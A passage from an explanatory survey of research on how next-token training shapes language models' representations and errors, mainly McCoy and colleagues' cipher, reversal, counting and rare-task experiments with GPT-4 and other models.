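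For comparison, probes for related quantities in the same embedding reached 50% to 61% accuracy. This is not a fair test of whether the network keeps only the information it needs, because those quantities depended on a token the network had not yet read. A better test uses the embedding one token later, when the network has read enough to work out the old probabilities but no longer needs them. The probe's accuracy on those probabilities then falls to about 66%. This result varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so it only moderately supports the idea that the network keeps only what it needs.

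In the remaining process, the network must choose among fixed hypotheses. The researchers picked one of 784 rectangles on a grid and generated points at random positions inside it. An ideal predictor rules out every rectangle that misses a point and favors smaller ones among the rest, because a small rectangle is more likely to produce points that close together. If two rectangles both contain all five points seen so far and one has twice the area of the other, the smaller one is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable. The probe identified the rectangle with 87.3% accuracy after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. When the grid had narrow and wide strips, accuracy fell to 66% after 20 points and 88.5% after 50.

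Some of these errors may come from the data rather than the network. If the true rectangle is seven units wide, there is a 4.6% chance that all 20 points miss the strip along its left edge, in which case even perfect inference would favor a smaller rectangle. With 50 points, the chance is only about 0.05%. A narrow strip is easier to miss, which would explain part of the drop on the uneven grid.

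These networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, so they could be compared with an exact ideal. Real text has no known generating process. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the expanded version of *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, moved closer to real text by studying topics. Unlike grammar, topic depends little on word order, so the words can be treated as roughly exchangeable. A football report with its words shuffled is still recognizably about football. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each document as a blend of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and found that large language models encode the blends it infers in both natural and artificial text. For natural text, however, nobody knows the true blend, so the models can only be compared with another method's estimate.

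Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, also began with the theory of optimal prediction. They calculated the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states of the process generating the sequences, and how those probabilities should be arranged as a transformer reads different sequences. For some processes, this arrangement is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and they found the predicted shapes in the network's internal values. A fractal is unlikely to appear by accident, so this is a more demanding test than decoding an average. The representations also held information about the entire future of the sequence, not just the next token. This is useful because two hidden states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens.

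Both of these studies trained networks on the process they later examined. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context*, instead gave existing language models sequences from artificial hidden Markov models in the prompt. On a diverse set of these, the models predicted with an accuracy close to the theoretical optimum. This shows that a model pretrained on ordinary text can sometimes predict an unfamiliar source almost optimally, though the study measured only the models' predictions and not what they represented.

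### The strengths that follow

An ideal predictor's most obvious strength is breadth, because it has to be able to continue every task that its training text illustrates. It must also infer which task is under way, as it would any other hidden source of the text. After "cat → tac, dog → god, bird →", a list of words spelled backward is a much more probable source than a list of translations, so "drib" should get a high probability even if the model has never seen this list. McCoy and colleagues point out that a single model can therefore learn many tasks that once needed separate specialized systems.

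An ideal predictor should also be good at inferring the topic of a text and facts about its author. "Colour" on a page makes "centre" more likely later. Technical vocabulary suggests an expert, and an expert's next sentence differs from a beginner's. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found parts of speech, sentiment and properties of the agent behind a text in embeddings. Their argument gives a reason to expect these findings, since each property helps predict the next word.

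Predicting the next word sometimes requires knowledge of the world as well as of language. Ku and colleagues argue that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events a text describes. To continue "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", a predictor needs to give a high probability to breaking. They therefore expect Bayesian models of ideal inference, which psychologists already compare with human judgment, to be useful for studying language models. In one study they describe, researchers used such a model to infer, from GPT-4's predictions, its implicit assumptions about how long things usually last or how large they usually are. The comparison is useful even when a real model falls short of the ideal, because researchers can see from the differences what they still need to explain.

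A perfect next-token predictor would also predict writers' mistakes. Suppose that 90% of writers get 1% of their sums wrong and the other 10% get 30% wrong. On a new page, the predictor would assign a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 4%. After two wrong sums on the same page, the writer is almost certainly from the error-prone group, so the predictor would raise the probability of another mistake to about 30%. The training objective rewards this behavior, although a user who wanted correct sums would consider it a fault.

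If the training text always solves a deterministic task correctly, this conflict disappears. The entropy of the answer is zero, and an ideal predictor makes no errors. McCoy and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, by which the best output for a given input is the one that maximizes

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

Suppose "Stay home" is a thousand times more common in ordinary text than "Stay here". The rot-13 form of "Stay here" is "Fgnl urer", while "Stay home" becomes "Fgnl ubzr". The probability that "Stay home" would produce "Fgnl urer" is therefore zero, no matter how common the phrase is. A perfect predictor would decode "Fgnl urer" as "Stay here" however rare that phrase is, and it would also correctly decode a string of random words.

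An ideal predictor would therefore be equally accurate on such tasks however probable the answer was. A real model that decodes common sentences better than rare ones must depart from this ideal. The simplest way this could happen is that the model gives wrong sentences a small probability when they should have none.

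## How errors are predicted when learning is imperfect

Unlike a perfect predictor, a trained network can't give a wrong answer a probability of exactly zero. Its last step exponentiates a score for every token and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. McCoy and colleagues derive their main predictions from this difference between perfect predictors and trained networks.

### The argument in four steps

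The derivation uses the two factors in Bayes' rule. The likelihood, P(input | output), is how probable the coded message is if a given sentence is its correct decoding. The prior, P(output), is how probable that sentence is as a piece of text, regardless of the code.

1. The model's task is to find the most probable output given the input. This is the one with the largest product of likelihood and prior, because the remaining term in Bayes' rule, P(input), is the same for every candidate.
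2. In a deterministic task, only the correct output has a likelihood above zero, so the prior cannot change the result.
3. A trained model has only a noisy estimate of the likelihood, which leaves some wrong outputs with a likelihood slightly above zero.
4. The prior now affects which product is largest, and a common wrong sentence can beat a rare correct one.

The first two steps are mathematical and hold for any system. The prediction depends on the third step and on an unstated assumption that the model estimates the prior better than the likelihood. If the model estimated how common sentences are as poorly as it understood the cipher, there would be less reason to expect its mistakes to favor common sentences. The assumption is plausible for ciphers because most of the training text is ordinary prose and very little of it is coded messages.

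McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behavior should resemble that of a system that multiplies a prior by a likelihood. This is a claim at Marr's computational level, and it does not require the network to contain a separate prior and likelihood.

### "Chanted" or "changed"

In one experiment, the researchers replaced one word in each news sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling. The correct decoding of one rot-13 message was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", which differ by one letter.

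As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model gives the coded message a likelihood of 0.90 if the word is "chanted" and 0.02 if it is "changed", and the sentence with "changed" is 100 times more common in ordinary text. With relative priors of 1 for "chanted" and 100 for "changed", multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.90 and 2.00. The model therefore favors the wrong answer by about 2.2 to 1, even though the likelihoods alone favor the right one by 45 to 1.

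| Likelihood of "changed" | Product for "chanted" | Product for "changed" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 2.00 | "changed" wins, 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Tie |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.50 | "chanted" wins, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | "chanted" is certain |

In general, a wrong output *w* beats the correct output *c* for an input *x* when its advantage in the prior is greater than its disadvantage in the likelihood:

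$$\frac{P(w)}{P(c)} > \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid w)}.$$

In the table, 100 is greater than 45 in the first row but less than 180 in the third. If we take logarithms, we can add the prior and the evidence.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) use this additive form to estimate a model's prior in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave three small models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.2, strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. Because the strings were random, no shift was a better answer than any other, and any stable preference had to come from the model. All three had clear preferences. The Gemma models favored low shifts, and the larger one strongly favored a single shift, which they suggest may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. Llama's preferences were more spread out and gave more weight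 to high shifts.

This is evidence that models prefer some ciphers to others even when the input gives no reason to. It does not test the condition above, because the researchers deliberately removed the evidence that would compete with the prior. The preferences may also be partly about numbers in general rather than ciphers. All three models were instruction-tuned, so the preferences may not come only from pretraining. Like McCoy and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the models carry out Bayesian inference.

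### Near misses and famous quotations

With a simple model of the noise, we can also work out what kind of errors to expect. Suppose a network matches each letter to its coded form correctly with probability *a*, and otherwise picks any of the other 25 letters at random. A wrong sentence that differs from the right one in *k* letters then has a likelihood that is lower by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{25a}{1-a}\right)^k.$$

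The sentence wins only if its prior is higher by more than this factor.

| Letters matched correctly | Prior advantage needed, one letter different | Two letters different |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,475 | 6.1 million |
| 90% | 225 | 50,625 |
| 50% | 25 | 625 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 39 |
| 1 in 26 (chance) | 1 | 1 |

With a prior advantage of 100, "changed" is the more probable answer if the network matches fewer than 80% of letters correctly. When accuracy is high, the errors should replace a rare word with a common one that has almost the same spelling. As accuracy falls, less similar sentences can also become the most probable answer. At chance accuracy, the message has no influence, and the answer is whatever text is most common.

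GPT-4's errors fit this pattern. On rot-13, its answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with 68.4 on rot-10, a rare shift. Its wrong answers on rot-10 were often well-known sayings. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Other errors show that the relevant prior is the probability of the output given the rest of the prompt, not simply how common a sentence is. When the correct answer in a rot-2 test was "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision" in ordinary text, but the prompt had mentioned ciphers and decoding, which made words on that subject more probable. This conditional probability is harder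 to estimate from a collection of web pages than how common a sentence is.

The first step of the derivation also simplifies how a model produces text. At temperature zero, a program picks the most probable token at each point, which does not always produce the most probable sentence. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, for a product of 0.18. Another opening word has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9, for a product of 0.36. The program picks the first word and misses the more probable sentence. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most probable complete sequence can be hard even when calculating each token's probability is easy. Choosing token by token makes little difference for "chanted" and "changed", because the coded message settles the rest of the sentence in either case. It could matter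 in tasks where an early token commits the model to a long answer.

### Why rare tasks should be harder

Task probability is how likely a task is to appear in a random sample of text. It affects accuracy through the noise in the likelihood, since a model that has seen few examples of a task has had little chance to learn it precisely. The training loss makes this worse. If *f* is the share of the training text that a context *c* takes up, the total loss is

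$$L = \sum_c f_c\,(H_c + D_c),$$

where *H* and *D* are the entropy and divergence in that context.

Suppose that one token in a million belongs to a rot-13 message and one in 100 million to a rot-12 message, and that the model's divergence is 2 nats per token on both. Rot-13 then adds 0.000002 nats to the average loss, and rot-12 adds 0.00000002. Learning rot-12 perfectly would reduce the loss only as much as improving rot-13 by 1%, from 2 nats to 1.98, or improving a type of text that makes up 1% of the collection by two millionths of a nat per token. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to correct even large errors on rot-12.

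*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar sum to explain why larger models predict text better. It treats a model's knowledge as a collection of separate skills, each either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently used skills first, so a small network reaches its capacity before learning the rare ones. The paper also assumes that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. If that minimum were a million tokens, 15 trillion tokens of text with the proportions above would contain enough rot-13 (15 million tokens) but not enough rot-12 (150,000). According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the same assumption, training on the same text again would not help because repetition adds no new examples of rare skills.

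Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, the 100th of which was about 630 times rarer than the most common. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. In real language models, however, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that most predictions depend on many skills. We should therefore expect accuracy to decline as tasks get rarer, without a sharp cutoff below which a model fails completely.

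How fast a network learns a task depends both on how much the task contributes to the loss and on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. This weakens the loss argument. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several optimizers in a simplified model with two tasks. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rarer task grew roughly in proportion to its rarity. With a method that uses only the direction of each change, the delay was the same however rare the task was. Adam, a popular optimizer for language models, fell in between. When they trained a small network with Adam on two tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rare task took only about twice as long to learn.

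*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result for a simple dataset and adds that rare tokens can together account for much of the loss. Rot-12 may contribute almost nothing, but text contains so many rare things that an optimizer that neglected them all would do badly. A hundredfold difference in frequency therefore does not imply a hundredfold difference in learning. Rare things still have few examples, however, and no optimizer can add information that the text does not contain.

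The order in which a network learns skills depends on more than their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews accounts in which some skills are prerequisites for others. Rot-12 requires counting and knowing the order of the alphabet, which are both common in text. A network that learned a general decoding procedure from rot-13 and rot-3 could apply it to rot-12 without seeing many examples of rot-12. The prediction that rot-12 is harder therefore depends on the network not generalizing fully from one shift to another.

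If a network learns rare tasks less well than common ones, the effects of task and output probability should reinforce each other. Suppose a network decodes 90% of letters correctly in rot-13 but only 50% in rot-12. According to the table of prior advantages, "changed" would have to be 225 times more common than "chanted" for the network to choose it wrongly in rot-13, but only 25 times more common in rot-12. If "changed" were 100 times more common, the network would get the sentence right in rot-13 and wrong in rot-12. This pattern should hold until the rare task becomes so hard that the network fails on common sentences too.

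### Why the input should matter less

P(input) dropped out in the first step of the derivation, so the probability of the input has no direct effect on which answer is most probable. It can matter only if the model estimates the likelihood less accurately for unusual inputs. McCoy and colleagues give the example of encoding "time" and "emit" in rot-13. A model has probably seen the encoded form of "time" more often than that of "emit". But "emit" is "time" spelled backward, so a model that converts letters one by one should encode both equally well. Only a model that has memorized the encoded forms of whole words should do better on "time".

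Neural networks usually handle new inputs well when these resemble familiar ones, so McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter only occasionally. They expected it to matter most for facts that cannot be worked out from the input, such as a person's birthday. Nothing in the name "Carrie Underwood" implies March 10, 1983, so a model can give this date only if it has learned it, which is more likely for people whose names appear often in the training text. GPT-4 did much worse on the birthdays of obscure public figures, even though Wikipedia lists the birthdays of everyone in the test.

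McCoy and colleagues expected task probability to have a more reliable effect than input probability. Both effects come from the amount of training data, but a network usually handles a familiar task on a new input more easily than a new task. They also expected output probability to have a broad effect, because it matters whenever the network is uncertain about the answer, and a network is almost never completely certain.

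| Probability | How it affects accuracy | When it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Through the prior, which favors common text | Whenever the model has some uncertainty about the answer |
| Task | Through the likelihood, which is noisier for rare tasks | Routinely, because networks generalize poorly to new tasks |
| Input | Through the likelihood, which may be noisier for rare inputs | Occasionally, mainly when the answer depends on memorized information |

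"Embers of Autoregression" did not predict whether output probability or task probability would matter more. It did argue that rot-13 should show a difference between the effects of output and input probability. Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, but decoding turns an improbable string into an ordinary sentence, and encoding does the reverse. If output probability matters more than input probability, decoding should be easier.

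### What the argument does not determine

The derivation predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, which depends on how noisy the likelihood is. GPT-4's accuracy differed by 9 percentage points between the most and least probable outputs when it formed acronyms, and by 81 points when it swapped articles with the words before them. The derivation would have been equally consistent with the larger difference occurring for acronyms.

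This account also does not predict which tasks a model has learned imprecisely, which creates a risk of circular reasoning. We could explain a probability effect by saying that the likelihood was noisy, and the absence of one by saying that the model had learned the task well. To avoid this, a researcher needs a separate measure of the noise, such as how often the model gets individual letters wrong when the message has no common alternative. McCoy and colleagues instead chose tasks on which they expected models to make errors, so their tests can show that the effects exist but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

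Other training objectives could produce the same effects. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to output probability, and any system that learns from statistics would probably be sensitive to task probability. The effects are therefore better evidence that a model learned from text statistics than that it learned by predicting one token at a time.

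Finally, the predictions about tasks require estimating how common each task is in the training text. Ku and colleagues note that this text is often unavailable outside the companies that built the leading models. GPT-4 decoded rot-1 and rot-3 better than rot-13, although rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained fewer forum posts, where rot-13 is popular, and more articles explaining ciphers, which tend to use shifts of 1 and 3. This is possible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it without the training text.

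Even with the full training text, a researcher would have to decide what counts as one task. Rot-12 messages are rare, shift ciphers in general are more common, and instructions to transform text are more common still. The predicted difficulty of rot-12 depends on which of these the researcher counts. The right choice depends on how far the network generalizes from one to another, which the training objective does not specify.

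## Testing the predictions with matched pairs of tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested their predictions with matched pairs of tasks, such as rot-13 and rot-12, that are equally complex but differ in how common they are in text. They also gave models the same task with likely and unlikely sentences. For the 2023 preprint, they tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the 2024 journal version, they added Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. All five models were instruction-tuned after pretraining. Newer models have since replaced them, so the accuracies below describe systems from 2023 and early 2024.

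| Task | What the model has to do | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Encode or decode a message | The shift, and how likely the sentence is |
| Pig Latin | Move each word's opening consonants to the end and add "-ay" | The ending, and how likely the sentence is |
| Reversal | Put a list of words in reverse order | How likely the sentence is |
| Article swapping | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | How likely the sentence is |
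| Acronyms | Join the first letters of seven words | Which letter to use, and how common the words are |
| Counting | Count the letters or words in a list | The length of the list, and what is in it |
| Linear function | Multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32 | The function, and the wording of the prompt |
| Sorting | Put words in alphabetical order | The direction |
| Birthdays | Give a public figure's date of birth | How often the name appears online |
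| Multiplication | Multiply two three-digit numbers | How the prompt writes the numbers |
| Keyboard cipher | Replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard | How much the prompt says about the keyboard |

Multiplication and the keyboard cipher test other consequences of training on text. A model that learns from word sequences may treat the same problem differently when it is written differently. GPT-4 multiplied correctly 46% of the time when the prompt used digits but 17% when it used words in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). The differences among its scores for digits, lowercase words and words in capitals could have been due to chance. The keyboard cipher tests the effect of lacking a body, since a model without one has never used a keyboard. GPT-4 encoded none of 100 sentences correctly when the prompt didn't list the substitutions, and only 12% when it listed all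 of them.

In most conditions each model answered 100 questions, and an answer usually had to match the correct one exactly to count as correct. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between two conditions is weak evidence of a real difference and a 40-point gap is strong evidence. The researchers also ran regressions to check that the effects remained after controlling for length and the other probabilities.

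In the spelling test of 1,000 words, GPT-4 made one mistake, "beckend" for "backend". GPT-3.5 spelled 998 words correctly if we count the 17 answers in which it separated the letters with hyphens instead of the requested spaces.

### Likely and unlikely sentences

McCoy and colleagues took the likely sentences from the 50 newest articles on Global Voices, a news service, in June 2023. They used the older model GPT-2 to find sentences in which no word was very surprising, and kept 100. To make less likely versions, they had another model, RoBERTa, replace words with unusual ones of the same length, and picked the strangest result that was still grammatical. For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences, keeping the first and last words in place.

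GPT-2 also supplied the probability of each sentence. The table gives the average logarithms for the cipher task.

| Set | Example | Decoded sentence | Rot-13 form |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | −58.4 | −302.6 |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | −86.3 | −304.5 |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | −144.5 | −306.9 |

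The coded messages are almost equally improbable in all three sets, so the sets differ mainly in how probable the answer is. The sentences average about 20 tokens, so if the logarithms are natural, a typical token had about a 1 in 20 chance of coming next in the first set and about a 1 in 1,500 chance in the last. The researchers didn't have the tested models' own probabilities and used GPT-2's estimates instead, but the difference is so large that GPT-4 would very likely rank the sets in the same order.

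GPT-4 did better on likely answers in every task where the researchers varied them.

| Task | Accuracy, most likely answers | Accuracy, least likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversal | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Article swapping | 83% | 2% |
| Acronyms | 76% | 67% |

The reversal result is the most surprising because the prompt already contains every word of the answer, and the model only has to copy the words in the opposite order. When the correct answer was "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings", GPT-4 wrote "True, not was he totally pleased with the paintings". It swapped "totally" and "he", which made the sentence slightly more like normal English.

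The largest gap, in article swapping, is the hardest to interpret. The input and the answer contain the same words in nearly the same order, so an unlikely answer comes with an unlikely input, and a regression could not separate their effects. The researchers therefore tried four versions of the task, varying the direction of the swap and whether the grammatical sentence was the input or the answer. GPT-4 scored 83% and 62% when the answer was grammatical, and 57% and 5% when the input was. These scores suggest that how likely the answer is matters most, but 62% and 57% are nearly the same, so the direction of the swap clearly matters too.

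A list of 30 items should be harder to count than a list of 29, but a language model might count it more accurately because "30" is much more common in text. The researchers gave the models lists of every length from 1 to 100 and found that accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10. GPT-4's accuracy at counting words had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how often the number appears in C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.70 with the number's size. Small numbers are both common and easy to count to, so these correlations don't clearly separate the effect of frequency from that of list length. A better test used twelve numbers, such as 30, 45 and 100, that are at least twice as common as their neighbors. The researchers compared each with the two numbers below it and the two above, so that the average length was the same. Both GPT models were much more accurate on the common numbers.

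### Which wrong answers the models gave

In the experiment that produced the "chanted" error, each sentence contained one unlikely word, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the ordinary version more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed "their owl" to "their own" and "otters" to "others".

This is strong evidence that the prior influences the output, since a model that was merely bad at the cipher would not tend to err in this direction. It is weaker evidence that language models are unusual, because people also correct odd sentences without noticing, and McCoy and colleagues expect that people would make the same mistakes on this test. Such corrections are often useful, for instance when the odd word is a typo.

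On rare shifts the answers had little to do with the message. Besides the speech from *Hamlet*, GPT-4's decodings of rot-10 included a motivational saying often credited to Aristotle and "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with a sheep added in the background. In the derivation, such answers come from the prior, meaning what is common in text generally. But famous lines and sentences that use every letter are natural sample messages for a page about ciphers, so GPT-4 may instead have produced what is common on such pages. Both explanations rely on the statistics of text, but they predict different errors in other tasks.

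### Common and rare versions of a task

To make these comparisons, the researchers had to estimate which version of each task is more common. For sorting, they counted phrases in C4, where "in alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often as "in reverse alphabetical order". For Pig Latin, they read every passage that mentioned it and recorded which rule each one described. For acronyms and linear functions, they relied on judgment. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy from the 2023 preprint, in which the rare cipher was rot-2. The journal version used rot-12.

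| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Rot-13 | 51% | Rot-2 | 2% |
| Encoding Pig Latin | Ending "-ay" | 39% | Ending "-uv", which the researchers invented | 13% |
| Acronyms | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |

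The tasks in each pair may not be equally difficult. The researchers did not run them on people, so they had no independent measure of difficulty. Most people would probably find first letters easier to pick out than second letters, and alphabetical order easier than its reverse. In those pairs, some of the gap could come from the task's difficulty rather than its frequency.

The cipher results are more convincing. GPT-4 scored 82% on rot-1, 76% on rot-3 and at least 50% on rot-13, the three most common shifts in C4, and less than 3% on every other shift. Rot-2 is not much harder than both rot-1 and rot-3 by any sensible measure of difficulty.

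Pig Latin allows a finer comparison, because people disagree about words that begin with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, another large public collection of text, the researchers found 68, 46, 26 and 8 passages that used these rules, in that order. The counts are small, but C4 gave similar proportions. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding fell from 42% on the most common variant to 23% on a rare one, although the prompt stated the rule each time and the variants treat most words identically. In one test sentence, GPT-4 wrote "inay" for "in" under three rules that don't allow it. That form is correct under the "-ay" rule, the second most common in the Pile.

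The arbitrary function is a good match for the familiar one, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Given the input 328, GPT-4 correctly converted it to 622.4, but for the arbitrary function it gave 457.6 when the correct answer was 490.2. To check whether this gap arose only because the arbitrary function's answers were less likely, the researchers chose new inputs so that both functions had the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the conversion and 0% on the arbitrary function.

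GPT-4 may have learned to calculate the conversion but do so reliably only in a familiar setting, or it may have memorized pairs of temperatures. The researchers limited one test to numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which ruled out 99.8% of the conversions they had found in C4. GPT-4 still did much better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. That points toward calculation, but its training text may have been large enough to include unusual temperatures. Accuracy also rose when the researchers added an uninformative sentence telling the model to return an answer based on an input, so the score of 33% depends partly on how the question was worded.

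Sorting was also a control. The phrases "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common in C4, so the method predicts no gap in accuracy between them. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. If models had trouble with any reversed order, descending lists should have been harder.

### Likely and unlikely inputs

As the derivation predicted, the probability of the input usually mattered little. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the most likely ones right, 10% of the middle set and 11% of the least likely, an effect that was barely statistically significant. The effect was not significant for GPT-4 in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. In counting, the results went in both directions. For example, GPT-3.5 counted letters better than emojis, while GPT-4 was slightly better with emojis, and the researchers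 could not explain why.

One test asked models for the birthdays of public figures. The researchers sorted the figures into four groups by how often their names appear in part of C4, from at least 2,000 mentions in the top group to between 5 and 19 in the bottom group. They matched the birthdays across groups; for example, the eighteenth person in every group was born on September 27, 1972. Any difference between groups therefore had to come from the names. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99% for the most mentioned group to 23% for the least mentioned, and GPT-3.5's fell from 99% to 9%.

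Decoding was also more accurate than encoding, as predicted. Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, but for ordinary sentences GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly and encoded only 21%. Reversing a list of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was a normal sentence and 86% when the input was. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern on both tasks. The usual way to encode is to move forward through the alphabet, and the usual way to decode is to move backward. Moving forward should be easier, so any effect of this difference should favor encoding.

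### Where the predicted gaps did not appear

The results were less uniform across the five models than GPT-4's numbers suggest. McCoy and colleagues report several comparisons in which the predicted difference was missing or too small to be significant.

| Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Acronyms that spell common or rare words | No significant difference |
| Llama 3 | Celsius conversion or the arbitrary function | Slightly better on the conversion, not significant |
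| Llama 3 | Encoding in common or rare Pig Latin variants | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.0 | Decoding likely or unlikely sentences | 0% on all of them |
| Gemini 1.0 | Celsius conversion or the arbitrary function | Poor on both |
| GPT-3.5 | Encoding in rot-13 or rot-12 | Close to 0% on both |

Gemini 1.0 and GPT-3.5 failed in both conditions here, so comparing the conditions is uninformative for these models. Llama 3 also scored near zero on the ciphers, although its few correct answers were most common at a shift of 13. None of these results should count as support, so the evidence on ciphers comes mostly from three models made by two companies.

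Claude 3's result on acronyms is an exception, though the derivation allows for it if the model had learned the task precisely. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests it had learned a more general procedure than the other models. It still did best at a shift of 13.

Better prompts and larger models raised accuracy, but the models still did better on common tasks and likely sentences than on rare tasks and unlikely sentences. This was true when the researchers gave models several worked examples first, and largely true when GPT-4 wrote out its steps. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on almost every task but had the same weaknesses.

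### Default and counterfactual tasks

Another group, Wu, Qiu and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They compared the default version of a task with a version that changes one assumption. For example, Python numbers the first item of a list 0, and the changed version asks what a program would do if the numbering started at 1. In the list "red, green, blue", item 1 is "green" in real Python and "red" in the changed version. A programmer who understands lists should be able to answer both versions.

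According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the experiments tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, an earlier Google model, on eleven tasks. The models did substantially worse on the changed versions of the tasks, whether or not they were prompted to reason step by step. They still mostly did better than chance, which suggests that they had some general ability and were not only repeating memorized answers.

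A model might fail the changed task because it misunderstood the change, so Wu and colleagues asked a separate question to check its comprehension. GPT-4 usually passed this check and still did worse on the changed task. McCoy and colleagues had no such check, but their cipher and Pig Latin prompts included the rule and one example, which makes misunderstanding less likely but doesn't measure it.

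However, the changed versions conflict with what the model has learned. A model told that Python counts from 1 may fail because its usual assumption is strong, rather than because the new one is rare. There is no usual assumption about which linear function to apply, and GPT-4 still did much worse on the rare one. McCoy and colleagues therefore regard the gap between default and changed tasks as one case of a general effect of task frequency. They also estimated how often several tasks appear in real text, which Wu's group did not do. The two studies have no tasks in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two runs of the same experiment would be.

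### Tests chosen from the objective and tests chosen from what users want

McCoy and colleagues use the term desideratum-focused evaluation for the more usual approach, which starts from an ability that people want. Tests chosen this way would be the same for any system. The researchers think both kinds of testing are necessary. How many of their findings would the usual kind have missed?

A test on ordinary sentences would probably have missed the effect of unlikely answers, in word reversal as much as in rot-13. GPT-4 would have scored about 97% on reversal, and the test would not have shown that its score falls to 53% on jumbled words. Adding special cases, as programmers do when they test software, would not have helped much, because these would usually be cases such as punctuation and letters near the end of the alphabet.

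Other researchers had already used the usual approach to find half of the counting result, that GPT-4 counts badly. A tester who suspected that long lists were the problem would have varied the length and been puzzled when models did better at 100 than at many smaller numbers. Only someone thinking about training text would have compared accuracy with how often people write each number.

The effect of rare tasks is easier to find without the method. Wu and colleagues found a version of it while studying how general the models' abilities are. A developer who needs lists in reverse alphabetical order will test that task and see the low score immediately. The risk is that a developer will test a familiar case, such as the Celsius conversion, and conclude that the model can apply any function of that form. Birthdays are the least impressive case for the method, since any test that included obscure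 people would have exposed the problem.

Asking the model how difficult a question is cannot replace either kind of test. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4's chat version, five each on counting 29 letters, swapping articles in a jumbled sentence and decoding rot-10. After each wrong answer, they asked GPT-4 to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

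## Other failures predicted from next-token training: false facts, reversed facts and planning

The tests so far mostly compare common text with rare text. Researchers have also used the training objective to explain why models invent facts, cannot recall a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned, and fail at a simple route-finding puzzle even after training on 200,000 examples.

### Why a base model invents birthdays

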